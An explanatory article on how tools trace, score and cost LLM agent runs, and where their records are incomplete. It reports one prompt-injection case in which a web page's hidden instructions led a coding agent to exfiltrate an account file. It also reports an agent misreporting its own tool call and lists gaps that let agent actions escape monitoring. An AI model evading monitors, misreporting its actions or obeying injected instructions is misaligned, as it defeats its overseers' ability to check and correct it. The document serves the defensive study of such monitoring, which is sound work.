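# The reliability of tools that trace and evaluate LLM applications

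## What tracing and evaluation tools do, and what reliability means

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in response to text. An LLM application is software that calls such a model, often together with document retrieval and other tools. Examples include chatbots, contract summarisers and assistants that handle customer complaints. Developers use products such as LangSmith, Langfuse, Arize Phoenix, Ragas, DeepEval and TruLens to record what these applications do and score how well they do it. These products mostly produce numbers, such as the cost of a request or the share of answers that passed a check, which developers use when they release a change or look for a fault.

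*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) explains why ordinary software testing fits LLM applications badly. The same prompt can produce different text on two calls, even with the model's randomness setting at zero, because of hardware arithmetic and how servers batch requests. Two answers can mean the same thing in different words, so comparing strings is of little use. Often nobody has written down what a good answer would be. Providers also update their models, sometimes without a new version number, so an application can behave differently even when its developer has changed nothing.

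### An agent run and its trace

Some LLM applications make one model call and return the text. In an agent, the model chooses a series of actions to carry out a task, and an agent run is one attempt at that task. Most of these actions are tool calls, which the monitoring company Datadog defines in *LLM Observability Terms and Concepts* as calls to a program or service with arguments that an LLM generated. The model outputs the name of a tool and its arguments. The surrounding software then executes the call, which might query a database or make a payment, and returns the result to the model as text.

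Take a shop's support agent. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The application sends this message to the model along with a list of available tools, and the model requests two of them: a search of the shop's refund policy and a lookup of the order. The application runs both and calls the model again with the results. The model now requests the refund tool, giving an order number and an amount, and the application executes that too. A third model call produces the reply, which tells the customer that the money is on its way. The run contains three model calls and three tool calls, and one further record encloses them all:

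```
agent run: refund request
├── model call 1     requests the policy and the order
├── tool call        policy retrieval
├── tool call        order lookup
├── model call 2     requests the refund
├── tool call        refund
└── model call 3     writes the reply to the customer
```

Each line of this tree is a span, the record of one timed step. The seven spans together form a trace, the stored record of the run. Several of these tools build on OpenTelemetry, an open standard. According to *Traces*, part of its documentation, every span carries its own identifier, one shared by the whole trace, and that of its parent. The span without a parent is the root, which here covers the whole agent run. A span also holds a start time, an end time and a set of attributes, which for a model call may include the model's name and the number of tokens (the word fragments by which providers count and bill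 text).

Terms vary between products. LangSmith, made by LangChain, uses "run" for a single step rather than the agent's whole attempt at a task, and the company's *Observability concepts* likens a run to a span in OpenTelemetry. Langfuse's *Core Concepts* calls these steps "observations". Both products record each exchange in a longer conversation as a separate trace and can group the traces, LangSmith into "threads" and Langfuse into "sessions". If the customer with the kettle writes back the next morning to complain that no money has arrived, that message starts a second trace, and a score attached only to the first will not reflect the complaint.

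### Tracing, testing and monitoring

Instrumentation is the code or system hook that produces spans while the application runs. LangSmith and Phoenix supply it for popular model providers and agent frameworks; for anything else, the developer marks the functions to record. The immediate use of a trace is debugging. If a customer got the wrong refund, a developer can open the trace and read the arguments passed to the refund tool, whereas without it they would have only the final reply.

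To test an application before release, the developer collects requests with known properties, runs the new version on each and scores the outputs. Commey calls such a collection a golden set and suggests 50 to 200 cases, few enough to run after every change. DeepEval, an open-source framework, structures evaluations like software unit tests, so a low score can block a release as a broken function would. Ragas is a library for the same stage. Its *Introduction* describes a loop in which a developer makes a change, runs the evaluation, reads the results and tries again, using metrics that an LLM computes.

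Commey's own experiment illustrates what this testing can catch. He ran two small open models on three tasks of 30 cases each, using five versions of the prompt. Stricter instructions about output format improved data extraction for both models. But when he added a list of generic rules to the end of the user's prompt, one of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, dropped from 26 passes out of 30 to 9 on a task that required answers to cite supplied documents and keep to their content. The cases expand a smaller hand-written set, and Commey presents the results as a demonstration that a harmless-looking change can do damage, not as an estimate of how often this happens.

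A test also needs a scope. DeepEval distinguishes end-to-end evaluation, which treats the application as a black box, from evaluation of single components and of the trajectory, the full sequence of steps. For the refund agent, an end-to-end test that compares the customer's message with the reply would pass a run that gave the customer the right reply but refunded someone else's order. A component test could check the arguments of the refund call alone, and a trajectory test could check that the agent read the policy before issuing the refund.

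Monitoring applies the same tools to live traffic, where users phrase things in ways that no test author thought of. Reference answers are usually missing because nobody labelled the requests in advance, so an evaluator has to work from the trace alone. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that takes a purely statistical approach. The system logs the start and finish of every agent, model call and tool use, and trains a neural network to compress and reconstruct the logs of normal operation. It treats a log that the network reconstructs poorly as an anomaly. Some of its features describe execution, such as duration and token counts, and others encode the text that the models produced. An agent that looked up the same order forty times would stand out on the execution features, but one that refunded the wrong order in the usual six steps would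 look normal on them, and detection would depend on whether the text revealed the error.

Some products span these categories. TruLens, an open-source tool maintained by the data company Snowflake, computes the same metrics on live traces or on a stored dataset. Phoenix, according to Arize AI's *What is Arize Phoenix?*, combines tracing with evaluation and also accepts evaluators from Ragas and DeepEval. A score shown in Phoenix may therefore come from a procedure that another group wrote, so knowing that the score appeared in Phoenix is not enough to identify how it was measured. Benchmarking is a separate activity that compares models with one another on standard tasks. According to a Machine Learning Mastery tutorial on evaluation tools, a benchmark result reveals almost nothing about whether a particular application works. That seems right, because the model behind the refund agent could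 rank first on every benchmark while the policy search returns the wrong document.

### Recorded facts, computed quantities and judgments

One row of a dashboard for the refund agent might show that the refund tool ran once, the run cost two cents, and the reply scored 0.9 for faithfulness (how well the retrieved documents support the reply). The three entries look alike but depend on different things.

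If the instrumentation worked, the trace contains a span showing that the refund tool ran, with its arguments and result. This record is valuable largely because it can contradict the agent's own account. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes an agent at Oracle's cloud division that reported searching the Montreal region when its call had specified Ashburn, an error that someone reading only the report would have missed.

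However, recorded facts are narrower than they appear. The default status of a span in OpenTelemetry is "Unset", which means that the operation completed without an error, so a refund to the wrong customer can have the same status as a correct one. Even a count of tool calls can depend on how operations are named. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists both `execute_tool` and `retrieval` as operation names, and the agent's policy search could reasonably carry either. A dashboard that counts only `execute_tool` spans would then report two or three tool calls for an identical run, depending on the name chosen. A record that a call took place also doesn't include the reason for it. Vispute and Kadam point out that two runs can make identical tool calls with different intentions, and that a model's stated reason may be a rationalisation after the event.

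Cost is a computed quantity because no component of the system observes it directly. A tool multiplies recorded token counts by prices from a table and adds up the results across spans, so errors in the counts, the prices or the sum can make the cost wrong. Duration is also computed, by subtracting the start time from the end time, and an introductory example in OpenTelemetry's documentation shows how this can fail. The root span lasts just under half a millisecond, but one of its child spans ends four hours after it began, evidently because of a typing error in the hour. Software that subtracted the two timestamps correctly would still report a four-hour step inside a half-millisecond operation. Errors in the inputs carry over to a computed quantity, but anyone who has the inputs and the formula can check it.

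The faithfulness score is a judgment made by an evaluator, which is any procedure that assigns a score or label to an output or a trace. Arize AI lists the usual kinds: checks in code, labels from people, and language models. A language model that evaluates by following a scoring prompt is called an LLM judge. Code can check formal requirements, such as whether a reply contains an order number. Judging whether a reply is polite, complete or faithful requires reading the text, which people do slowly. Commey estimates that a thousand evaluations cost about $1,000 or more with human raters and $10 to $50 with an LLM judge. He compiled these rough orders of magnitude from earlier studies and did not measure them, but a gap that large is a large part of why LLM judges do so much of the scoring.

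The software stores each judgment next to the facts it recorded. In LangSmith, a piece of feedback consists of a tag and a score, linked to a step by that step's identifier. This layout is practical, but it makes the score look as reliable as the span's timestamp, even though the same judge might give a reply 0.9 the first time and 0.7 the second.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement stays the same when the thing measured has not changed. Validity is the degree to which a measurement reflects the property its users think it measures. A measurement can easily have one without the other.

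Suppose the shop checks its agent with a rule that passes any reply containing the word "refund". This evaluator is perfectly repeatable, meaning it always gives the same input the same score. But it also passes a reply that wrongly refuses a refund, and one that promises a refund after the payment call has failed. Running the check again would not expose these errors, because the scores would not change.

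LLM judges can fail in the same way, and people are less likely to notice. The tutorial from Machine Learning Mastery seems to illustrate this by accident. It sets up a DeepEval test in which an LLM judge checks whether a reply accurately reflects a company's refund policy, with a pass mark of 0.7. The test gives the judge the customer's question and the reply, which offers a refund within 30 days, no questions asked, but it doesn't give the judge the policy. The judge can therefore assess at most whether the reply sounds like a refund policy. If it returned 0.8 a hundred times and the shop's real limit were 14 days, all hundred passes would be wrong. The tutorial's second test case, which is supposed to fail, has a reply that restricts refunds to unopened items. If a shop does impose this condition, a judge that consistently gave the intended result would fail a correct answer every time.

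A subtler problem is that readers can mistake a valid score for one property as a measure of another. In an example from TruLens, a support agent called a tool with the wrong arguments, so the model received the wrong policy and gave the customer a wrong answer. The company says that correcting the call raised the correctness score from 0.27 to 0.90. Faithfulness measures how well the retrieved text supports the answer, so an answer that follows the wrong policy exactly can still be entirely faithful. A high faithfulness score would then be accurate, but it would mislead anyone who took it to mean that the customer got the right answer.

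Reliability does not guarantee validity, but unreliability limits it. If a judge passes a reply on Monday and fails the identical reply on Tuesday, one of the verdicts is wrong. Averaging over many repetitions can make the score more stable, but if the judge is biased, the average will settle on the wrong value.

A test of reliability requires that the thing measured stay the same, but an agent can reply differently to the same request. If a developer sends the refund request twice and gets scores of 0.9 and 0.6, the agent may have written two different replies and the judge may have scored both correctly. To learn about the judge, the developer has to score one stored reply repeatedly. Many before-and-after comparisons mix variation in the agent with variation in the judge, and a single score from each version cannot separate them.

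### Measuring agreement

When there is no certain answer, people usually test an evaluator by comparing it with another evaluator, human or model. The obvious statistic is the percentage of cases on which the two agree, but it makes evaluators look more reliable than they are whenever one label is much more common than the other.

Let two LLM judges each examine the same 100 runs of the refund agent. Each passes 90 and fails 10, and they agree on 84. These totals fix every cell of the table:

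| | Judge B passes | Judge B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A passes | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Judge A fails | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Agreement of 84% sounds respectable. But two judges who never read the runs and handed out passes at random, each at a rate of 90%, would both pass a given run with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. They would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

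$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.84 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = \frac{0.02}{0.18} \approx 0.11$$

The denominator is the largest possible improvement over chance agreement, and kappa is the fraction of that improvement the judges achieve. It equals 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and is negative when judges agree less often than expected by chance. At 0.11, these two judges agree only slightly more often than expected by chance. In the table, they share only two failures, compared with the one expected by chance, so a developer who investigated the runs that judge A failed would mostly be reading different runs from a colleague who relied on judge B. The 82 shared passes are little reassurance because the developer is looking for failures.

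Kappa depends heavily on how common each label is. If each judge had passed 50 runs and failed 50, with the same 84 agreements, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.68. A low kappa on an application that rarely fails may therefore reflect the scarcity of failures as much as the quality of the judges. The estimate is also unstable when there are few failures. If the two judges had shared three failures instead of two, with each still failing ten runs, agreement would rise to 86 and kappa would double to 0.22. A reported kappa is much more informative when the underlying table is reported with it.

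A high kappa also doesn't show that either judge is right, since two judges can make the same mistake. The usual remedy is to compare their judgments with human labels. Commey treats human evaluation as the primary reference point for subjective qualities, but notes that it varies with the scoring instructions, the raters' expertise and how well the raters agree. Human raters therefore also need to be tested for agreement before anyone uses their labels as the standard.

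Studies of evaluators also often report Krippendorff's alpha and Spearman correlation. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It allows for any number of raters, missing scores and graded scales, and for the table above it is about 0.12, close to kappa. Spearman correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how similarly two evaluators rank a set of outputs and ignores the level of their scores. If one judge scores every reply exactly 0.2 below another, their Spearman correlation is 1, but at a threshold of 0.7 the stricter judge fails every reply that the other passes with a score below 0.9.

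## How a tool records an agent run, and what it misses

Developers compute costs, trace failures and score answers from stored spans, so a step without a stored span is missing from all three. The trace of the kettle refund contained one span for every step. A trace is that complete only if the developer set up every part of the application to produce spans and every span reached storage.

### From a running step to a stored span

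Most tools create spans by wrapping functions. *Traccia* (2026) describes a typical example, a monitoring platform built on OpenTelemetry. When the application starts, a call to `init()` sets where to send spans and what share of them to keep. The developer then writes `@observe()` above the definition of an agent's function. Each call to that function opens a span, logs the inputs and outputs, and closes the span when the function returns. The ready-made instrumentation for popular libraries usually works similarly.

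When the wrapper opens a span, it stores the identifier of the currently active span as the parent. Within one process, the tracing library keeps track of the active span in memory. But if the shop runs its refund tool as a separate service, the two programs share no memory, so the identifiers must be sent with the request, usually in a header called `traceparent`. The W3C Trace Context standard defines the header's format. *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026), a paper on cost accounting for multi-agent systems, describes this standard as the basis for assembling traces across services.

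The wrapper also attaches attributes. With OpenTelemetry's names, the record of the refund call might look like this:

```
name                         execute_tool issue_refund
trace ID / span ID           7c1e... / b204...
parent span ID               a91f...
start / end                  10:42:07.120 / 10:42:07.910
status                       Unset
gen_ai.operation.name        execute_tool
gen_ai.tool.name             issue_refund
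gen_ai.tool.call.arguments   {"order": "K-2207", "amount": 39.00}
gen_ai.tool.call.result      {"accepted": true}
```

Some or all of this record can still be lost. A sampler may discard it to save storage, or a filter may remove the arguments because they contain customer data. An exporter then sends what remains to a backend, the server that stores and displays traces. The backend has its own rules for how long to keep data and which fields users can search. Exporters often send finished spans in batches, so if the application crashes, spans still waiting in memory can be lost, including any that would have explained the crash.

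Real traces tend to be much longer than seven spans. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a study of fault detection that recorded its agents with Langfuse, reports tens to a few hundred spans for a typical run, and 64 for a representative run of a database assistant. Its traces also contain spans for memory operations, delegation between agents, and guardrail decisions (guardrails are checks that can block an input or action). A tool that wraps only model and tool calls would omit these spans.

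### Observing from the application, a gateway or the operating system

Instrumentation inside the application can access anything the program holds in memory, including the agent's name, the function that called a tool and the exact arguments. But it covers only wrapped code, and the wrappers can break when a library changes. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach brittle and points out that an agent can escape it with a single shell command.

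A gateway is a server that forwards model requests from many applications to the providers. One installation can record the model requested, the model that answered, token counts, delays and errors, and the only code change each application needs is to send its requests through the gateway. Wang (2026), writing in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* for TrueFoundry, which sells such a gateway, acknowledges that its records are not a complete agent trace. They leave out planning, retrieval and tools that run inside the application, as well as any model call that bypasses the gateway.

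For the refund agent, a gateway would record three model calls. It would also receive the tools' results, because the application includes them as text in its next request to the model. But this text is only the application's account of what the tools returned. The gateway would not record the payment request itself or how long the payment took.

Programs start other programs, open files and make network connections through the operating system. Recording at that level covers software that nobody instrumented, and it doesn't depend on the agent framework. But the record shows processes and files, without identifying agents or actions such as refunds. According to Zheng and colleagues, a system-level monitor cannot distinguish an agent writing a data analysis script from a compromised agent writing malicious code.

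The popular products record mostly from inside the application. In *ExecWeave*, Wong and Chen (2026) checked the documentation of LangSmith, Langfuse, Phoenix, AgentOps and W&B Weave in September 2026 and found that none of the material they cite describes independent recording of the operating system as a built-in feature. Users can still send these products custom spans made from system data, so the gap is in what the products collect by default.

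### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

Two libraries can produce valid spans but give the same fact different names, so OpenTelemetry publishes semantic conventions, which are agreed names and meanings for spans and attributes. In the conventions for generative AI, the span for a model call has the operation `chat`, `text_completion` or `generate_content` (Greptime, 2026). The span for running an agent has the operation `invoke_agent`, and the span for running a tool has `execute_tool`.

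Phoenix uses OpenInference, a related set of conventions. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing failures from traces, describes OpenInference as an extension of OpenTelemetry with its own instrumentation for model calls, retrieved context and tools. The paper also notes that such standards define how software captures and exchanges evidence, but don't guarantee that a trace contains enough evidence to diagnose a failure.

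Sources disagree about whether OpenTelemetry's conventions are finished. Shah (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, reported on 22 June that the project had released a stable specification. The article gives no version number, and its sample code uses the attributes `gen_ai.system` and `gen_ai.prompt`, both of which OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* page lists as deprecated. Wang checked the project's repository on 21 August and found the conventions still marked "Development", with no official release. *The Two-Ledger Model* gives the same status.

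Around June, OpenTelemetry moved the definitions from its main repository to a dedicated one so that they could change on their own schedule. Its *Moved* notice now stands where the old conventions were. Shah may have mistaken the new repository for a stable release. The best evidence is that the conventions were still in development in late August 2026, and attribute names could still change.

Some names have already changed. `gen_ai.system` became `gen_ai.provider.name`, and the token counts `gen_ai.usage.prompt_tokens` and `gen_ai.usage.completion_tokens` became `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` and `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens`. At least one value also changed, from `xai` in the old provider attribute to `x_ai` in the new one. If a developer updated only the attribute's name in a dashboard filter for xAI, its calls would still be missing from the dashboard.

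To avoid breaking existing dashboards, OpenTelemetry specified that libraries following version 1.36.0 or earlier should keep producing the old names by default. A developer switches to the new ones with a setting called `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN`. As a result, two libraries in one application can follow different versions. If the shop's dashboard adds up `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, it will omit every span that still carries `gen_ai.usage.prompt_tokens`, and the total will be too low without any error appearing. Anhaia's *GenAI Semantic Conventions in 2026* describes a similar case in which a filter on `gen_ai.request.model` hides the spans of a library that writes `llm.model_name`.

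Even when an attribute is named correctly, its value may be a guess. Many providers accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a library written for OpenAI may be sending requests to another company's model. OpenTelemetry warns that the recorded provider is based on the information available to the instrumentation and may differ from the actual one.

#### Content and evaluation results

Recording the text of prompts and answers is optional. An early version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* allowed libraries to capture this text but required any that did to provide a way to turn capture off, partly for privacy and partly because the text can be very large. Later versions mark system instructions and input messages as "Opt-In", meaning a library should leave them out unless the developer asks for them. A trace made with default settings can therefore contain every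 model call with its duration and token counts, but none of the text that an LLM judge would need.

Retrieval has a similar gap. For each retrieved document, the conventions recommend recording at least an identifier and a relevance score, so a span can follow them without containing the document's text. Suppose the shop wants to check a month later whether the agent's reply was faithful to the refund policy. The trace identifies the policy document, but if someone has edited it since, the judge will compare the reply with text the agent never received. Running the evaluator during the request or storing the text in the trace would avoid this problem.

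OpenTelemetry also defines an event, `gen_ai.evaluation.result`, for attaching a score to a trace. The standard only carries the result, and other software has to produce it, as Wang stresses. The attributes for evaluations are the metric's name, a numerical value, a label such as "pass" and an explanation. The label matters because a value of 1 could mean "relevant" in one system and "not relevant" in another, as OpenTelemetry notes. None of these attributes is specifically for the judge model or the scoring prompt, so unless a tool records both, someone who reads the score later may be unable to tell how it was produced.

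### How spans and their contents go missing

If nobody wrapped the shop's order lookup, the trace of the refund would contain six spans instead of seven. A reader might notice an unexplained pause between two model calls or, if the tool captured the model's output, see that the model had requested the lookup. Otherwise the trace would look the same as one from an agent that issued a refund without checking the order. An investigator has to establish that an action would have produced a span before treating a missing span as evidence that the action didn't happen.

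Subprocesses (programs started by other programs) leave a less obvious gap, because the trace does contain a span for the tool that started them. Wong and Chen describe a coding agent that runs a shell command, which starts a language runtime that reads source files, writes a report and contacts a server. The application's trace may contain only a single tool call with the command and its output, and omit the file and network activity. A tracing tool's own limits can also leave gaps. *Traccia* caps nested spans at ten levels by default, to stop a runaway loop from exhausting memory, so very deep chains of calls may lose their innermost steps.

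Links between spans can break even when every step produces a span. If the refund service ignores the `traceparent` header, its spans will form a separate trace with its own root. The backend will then hold two incomplete traces for one request, and counts of runs or averages per run may be wrong. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system in which five agents each write their own log. To follow one request, an engineer has to join the logs of all the agents it reached. This would be unnecessary if the agents passed the trace context to one another.

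A tool also needs an identifier to group traces into conversations. Honeycomb, an observability company, requires `gen_ai.conversation.id` on every span in a conversation, whereas OpenTelemetry asks for it on agent spans only when it is available. A library can therefore follow OpenTelemetry's conventions and still produce spans that Honeycomb cannot group. Without the identifier, the customer's complaint about the missing money would be hard to connect to the refund that caused it.

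Redaction deliberately removes evidence from a trace. TrueFoundry offers an export option that, according to Wang, deletes three fields containing inputs and outputs but keeps token counts, delays and model details. The resulting trace can still be used to study speed, and probably cost, but not to check whether the agent refunded the right order. Truncation can do more damage than deletion because the field still looks usable. If a tool keeps only the first part of a long refund policy and the relevant clause is near the end, an LLM judge will find no support for a correct answer and may mark it as unfaithful.

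Conflicting exporters can lose spans or duplicate them. Traccia's `init()` sets up a tracer provider, the component that creates and routes spans, for the whole application. If the shop installs a second tool that is also designed to control this component, their startup order may determine where the spans go, and one dashboard may stay empty. Or both tools may work and record the same model call separately, which can lead a backend to count its tokens twice. A developer can detect most of these faults by running a request with known steps and comparing the stored trace with those steps. The check is worth repeating after upgrading any library involved.

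### Sampling

A busy application can produce more traces than its developer wants to pay to store. The simplest remedy is head sampling, in which the tool randomly chooses whether to keep a trace when the run starts. The choice normally covers the whole trace, because sampling spans individually would leave few traces complete.

Suppose the shop's agent handles 100,000 runs and refunds the wrong order in 30 of them, and the tool keeps 1% of runs at random. The sampler discards each faulty run with probability 0.99, so the probability of keeping at least one is

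$$1 - 0.99^{30} \approx 0.26$$

The shop will store about a thousand traces, but there is a 74% chance that none of them will contain the fault. The chance of storing two or more faulty runs, which the shop would need to look for a pattern, is below 4%. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, it would have to sample about 9.5% of its traffic. At a 1% sampling rate, the fault would have to affect about 300 runs to give the shop the same chance.

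A sampler that decides at the start of a run whether to keep its trace cannot take the outcome into account. OpenTelemetry lists five attributes that instrumentation should supply when it creates an agent span, so that a sampler can use them: the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. A developer could use these to keep more traces from a newly introduced model, for example, but none of them indicates whether the agent will make a mistake, such as refunding the wrong order.

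Tail sampling postpones the decision until the run has finished. The tool might keep every trace that contains an error or took unusually long, plus 1% of the rest. If the rule matches all 30 faulty runs, the shop keeps all 30. But a wrong refund may not produce an error or a delay. If the rule matches none of the 30, the chance of keeping at least one is again 26%. If it matches half of them, the shop keeps those 15 and has a 14% chance of keeping at least one of the others. Tail sampling therefore works best for faults that the developer anticipated. A specific check, such as comparing the refunded order number with the one in the customer's message, would catch many more wrong refunds than a general rule about errors.

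It also takes more resources to run, because some component has to hold every span, including those from other services, until the run is over. The end of a run is hard to identify when an agent waits overnight for a person to approve a refund. The stored traces are also no longer representative of the traffic. If the shop keeps all 30 faulty runs and about 1,000 ordinary ones, faults make up 2.9% of the stored traces but only 0.03% of the traffic. An analyst can correct for this by counting each randomly kept trace as 100 runs, if the tool recorded why it kept each trace.

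### Whether a recorded action took effect

Even a complete trace doesn't show whether the recorded actions had their intended effects. In the example, the refund span records that the refund tool returned `accepted: true` to the application. The tool may have placed the payment in a queue, and the payment company may have rejected it an hour later. The span would then be an accurate record of the call even though the customer had not received the refund.

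Wong and Chen describe this as a lack of independent observation. An application can put almost any fact into a span, but the span comes from the software being examined. They point out that a declared shell command does not prove the corresponding process ran. Conversely, an operating system can record that a process contacted a server without recording which agent prompted the contact. Connecting the two records requires an inference, which can be wrong.

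#### AgentSight

AgentSight tries to make this connection using eBPF, a technology for running small, safety-checked programs inside the operating system's kernel. One program attaches to the functions that applications call to send and receive encrypted data, where it can read prompts and responses in plain text. Another records new processes, opened files and network connections. AgentSight then links a model's response to later system activity by checking whether the activity came from a descendant of the agent's process, whether it followed within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether file names, addresses or commands from the response reappear in it. A second language model assesses the combined record for suspicious activity.

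Zheng and colleagues tested this on three scenarios. In the first, they asked a coding agent to build a project whose README file led to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent followed them and sent a system file listing user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model identified the attack. An ordinary application trace might have shown only that a script ran successfully. In the other two scenarios, AgentSight revealed an agent that kept repeating a failed web search and a team of six coding agents that delayed one another by locking files.

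The method worked in these demonstrations, but they don't establish how often it works, because the paper reports no rates of missed attacks or false alarms. The second model's verdict is also the same kind of judgment as an LLM judge's score, although it is based on system records.

AgentSight's reported overhead is low, averaging 2.9% across three tasks. With three runs per condition, it lengthened a repository analysis by 3.4%, a code-writing task by 4.9% and a compilation by 0.4%. The code-writing task took 22.5 seconds without AgentSight and 23.6 with it. A model's response time can easily vary by a second between calls, and the paper gives no measure of spread, so the individual percentages are quite uncertain.

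#### ExecWeave

Zheng and colleagues claim that their three signals together definitively establish what caused what. ExecWeave makes a weaker claim. When an agent declares a command, an optional component searches for a matching process within a window of at most three seconds. It links the command to a process only if it finds exactly one candidate, and it labels the link as inferred and non-causal.

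Wong and Chen tested this rule on constructed event records. When several processes matched, it made no link, while a rule that always picked the nearest candidate made false links. But when they removed the true process and left one similar process, ExecWeave could link the command to the wrong process. A unique match is therefore good evidence only if the record of processes is complete. AgentSight's signals could plausibly fail in the same way, for instance if two agents run the same command at almost the same time and one of the events is missing.

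ExecWeave's portable collector will often produce incomplete records because it takes snapshots of the running processes at intervals and misses any process that starts and ends between two snapshots. If the snapshots were perfectly regular, the chance of recording a process would be its lifetime divided by the interval, up to a maximum of 100%. The table compares this estimate with Wong and Chen's measurements, which used 30 trials for each combination.

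| Median lifetime of process | Interval between snapshots | Recorded | Simple estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 ms | 20 ms | 18 of 30 (60%) | 82% |
| 36 ms | 50 ms | 17 of 30 (57%) | 72% |
| 61 ms | 100 ms | 21 of 30 (70%) | 61% |
| 263 ms | 500 ms | 13 of 30 (43%) | 53% |
| 513 ms | 500 ms | 30 of 30 (100%) | 100% |
| 16 ms | 500 ms | 0 of 30 (0%) | 3% |

Most of the results are compatible with the estimate, given the small number of trials. The clearest shortfall is at the shortest interval, where delays in scheduling the snapshots probably matter most. Many useful commands finish within a few tens of milliseconds, so if a process is missing from this record, that is weak evidence that the command never ran.

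The collector also slowed tasks substantially. Wong and Chen ran identical work with and without it and measured median increases in running time of 408.8% for a short task (roughly 0.4 seconds), 85.2% for a medium one (roughly 1.1 seconds) and 62.3% for a long one (roughly 2.6 seconds). These tasks consisted largely of file operations and some process launches, whereas AgentSight's tasks included long waits for a model or a compiler, so the two systems' percentages aren't directly comparable. ExecWeave would probably slow an agent that spends two minutes waiting for a model by a much smaller percentage.

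Wong and Chen also ran ExecWeave once with a real agent framework, AutoGen, and a small model on the same machine. ExecWeave recorded all four model requests and responses and matched the agents to the framework's process. This run confirms that the parts work together in one configuration. Wong and Chen took all their measurements on Linux, although the portable collector also supports Windows and macOS.

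ExecWeave can record more on Linux, where it can follow individual requests from a process to the operating system, but it still records only that the process opened a file, not which bytes the process read or wrote. The records are also ordinary files, so someone with access to the machine could alter them without detection unless a separate system reveals tampering.

Recording on the shop's computer cannot cover the processes of a hosted model or a remote tool, because those run on other computers. For the refund agent, system-level recording could confirm that a process contacted the payment company, and a system like AgentSight might capture the company's reply. The shop would have to check the payment company's records to establish that the customer received the money.

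## How accurate token counts and cost figures are

Tracing tools calculate the cost shown on a dashboard from token counts. Most providers return a usage field with each response that gives the number of input and output tokens they intend to bill, and the tool can copy these numbers into the span. If the field is missing, the tool can estimate the count by running a tokenizer on the stored text.

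Estimates are badly wrong for reasoning models, which generate text to work through a problem before they answer. Providers bill this text as output but usually don't show it. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a response from OpenAI's o4-mini whose usage field lists 2,950 output tokens, of which 2,624 were hidden reasoning. A tool that counted only the visible answer would have recorded 326 tokens and missed 89% of the output.

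According to Langfuse's *Token & Cost Tracking*, the product no longer estimates tokens for any model because estimates can misprice reasoning and cached input. The company announced the change in November 2026. Langfuse now records no cost for a call that arrives with neither usage data nor a cost. This is better than a bad estimate, but it makes the day's total too low.

### Pricing the refund run

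Langfuse prices a call by matching the model name in the span to an entry in its price table, which lists a separate price for each type of token. If the application supplies its own cost, Langfuse stores that instead.

The types matter mainly because of caching. Models keep no memory between calls, so the refund agent resends its instructions, its tool descriptions and the conversation so far with every call. The provider can store its processed version of this repeated text and charge much less for reading it again. With $n$ for token counts and $p$ for prices, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, give the cost of a call as

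$$C = (n_{\text{in}} - n_{\text{cached}})\,p_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{cached}}\,p_{\text{cached}} + n_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}$$

Suppose the refund agent's three model calls use 15,000 input tokens, of which 10,000 come from the cache, and 1,000 output tokens. The provider charges $2 per million input tokens, a tenth of that for cached reads and $10 per million output tokens, with no charge for writing to the cache. The 5,000 uncached input tokens then cost $0.010, the cached ones $0.002 and the output $0.010, which makes $0.022 in total. Common mistakes give very different figures for the same run:

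| Calculation | Cost of the run |
|---|---|
| Each token counted once, at its own price | $0.022 |
| All input at the full price | $0.040 |
| Cached tokens charged at the full price and again at the cached price | $0.042 |
| Correct prices, but every call counted twice | $0.044 |
| All input at the full price, and the enclosing span's totals added to those of its children | $0.080 |

A backend that adds up the tokens on every span counts each token twice if the instrumentation records the run's totals on the enclosing agent span as well as on each model call. Langfuse avoids this problem by calculating costs only for spans labelled as model calls or embeddings (conversions of text into lists of numbers, often for search), unless a developer gives the agent span one of those labels.

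The flat-price error can be much larger in real agents than in this example. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) examined a company's coding agents, using Langfuse data for their calls to Claude Opus. Cache reads made up 99.3% of the 15.31 billion input tokens, and caching saved 88.6% according to the paper's cost model. A dashboard that ignored the discount would have shown nearly nine times the true cost.

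Caching also affects comparisons between designs. In *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* (2026), the same comparison showed a saving of 37% with all input priced as uncached, 30% with all input priced as cached, and 43% in the provider's actual charges. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026), an analysis of 2,848 agent runs, explains that a large cut in tokens may save little money because the agent rereads cached tool output on later turns at a tenth of the input price.

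### Counts that are too high or too low

Providers define input tokens differently. According to Langfuse's *LLM cost management*, OpenAI's count includes cached tokens, whereas Anthropic's excludes cache reads. Langfuse gives an example of an OpenAI-style response with 17,903 input tokens, 17,817 of them from the cache. At the refund agent's prices, this input costs about $0.004. A tool that stored both numbers as separate token types would count the cached tokens twice and report about $0.039.

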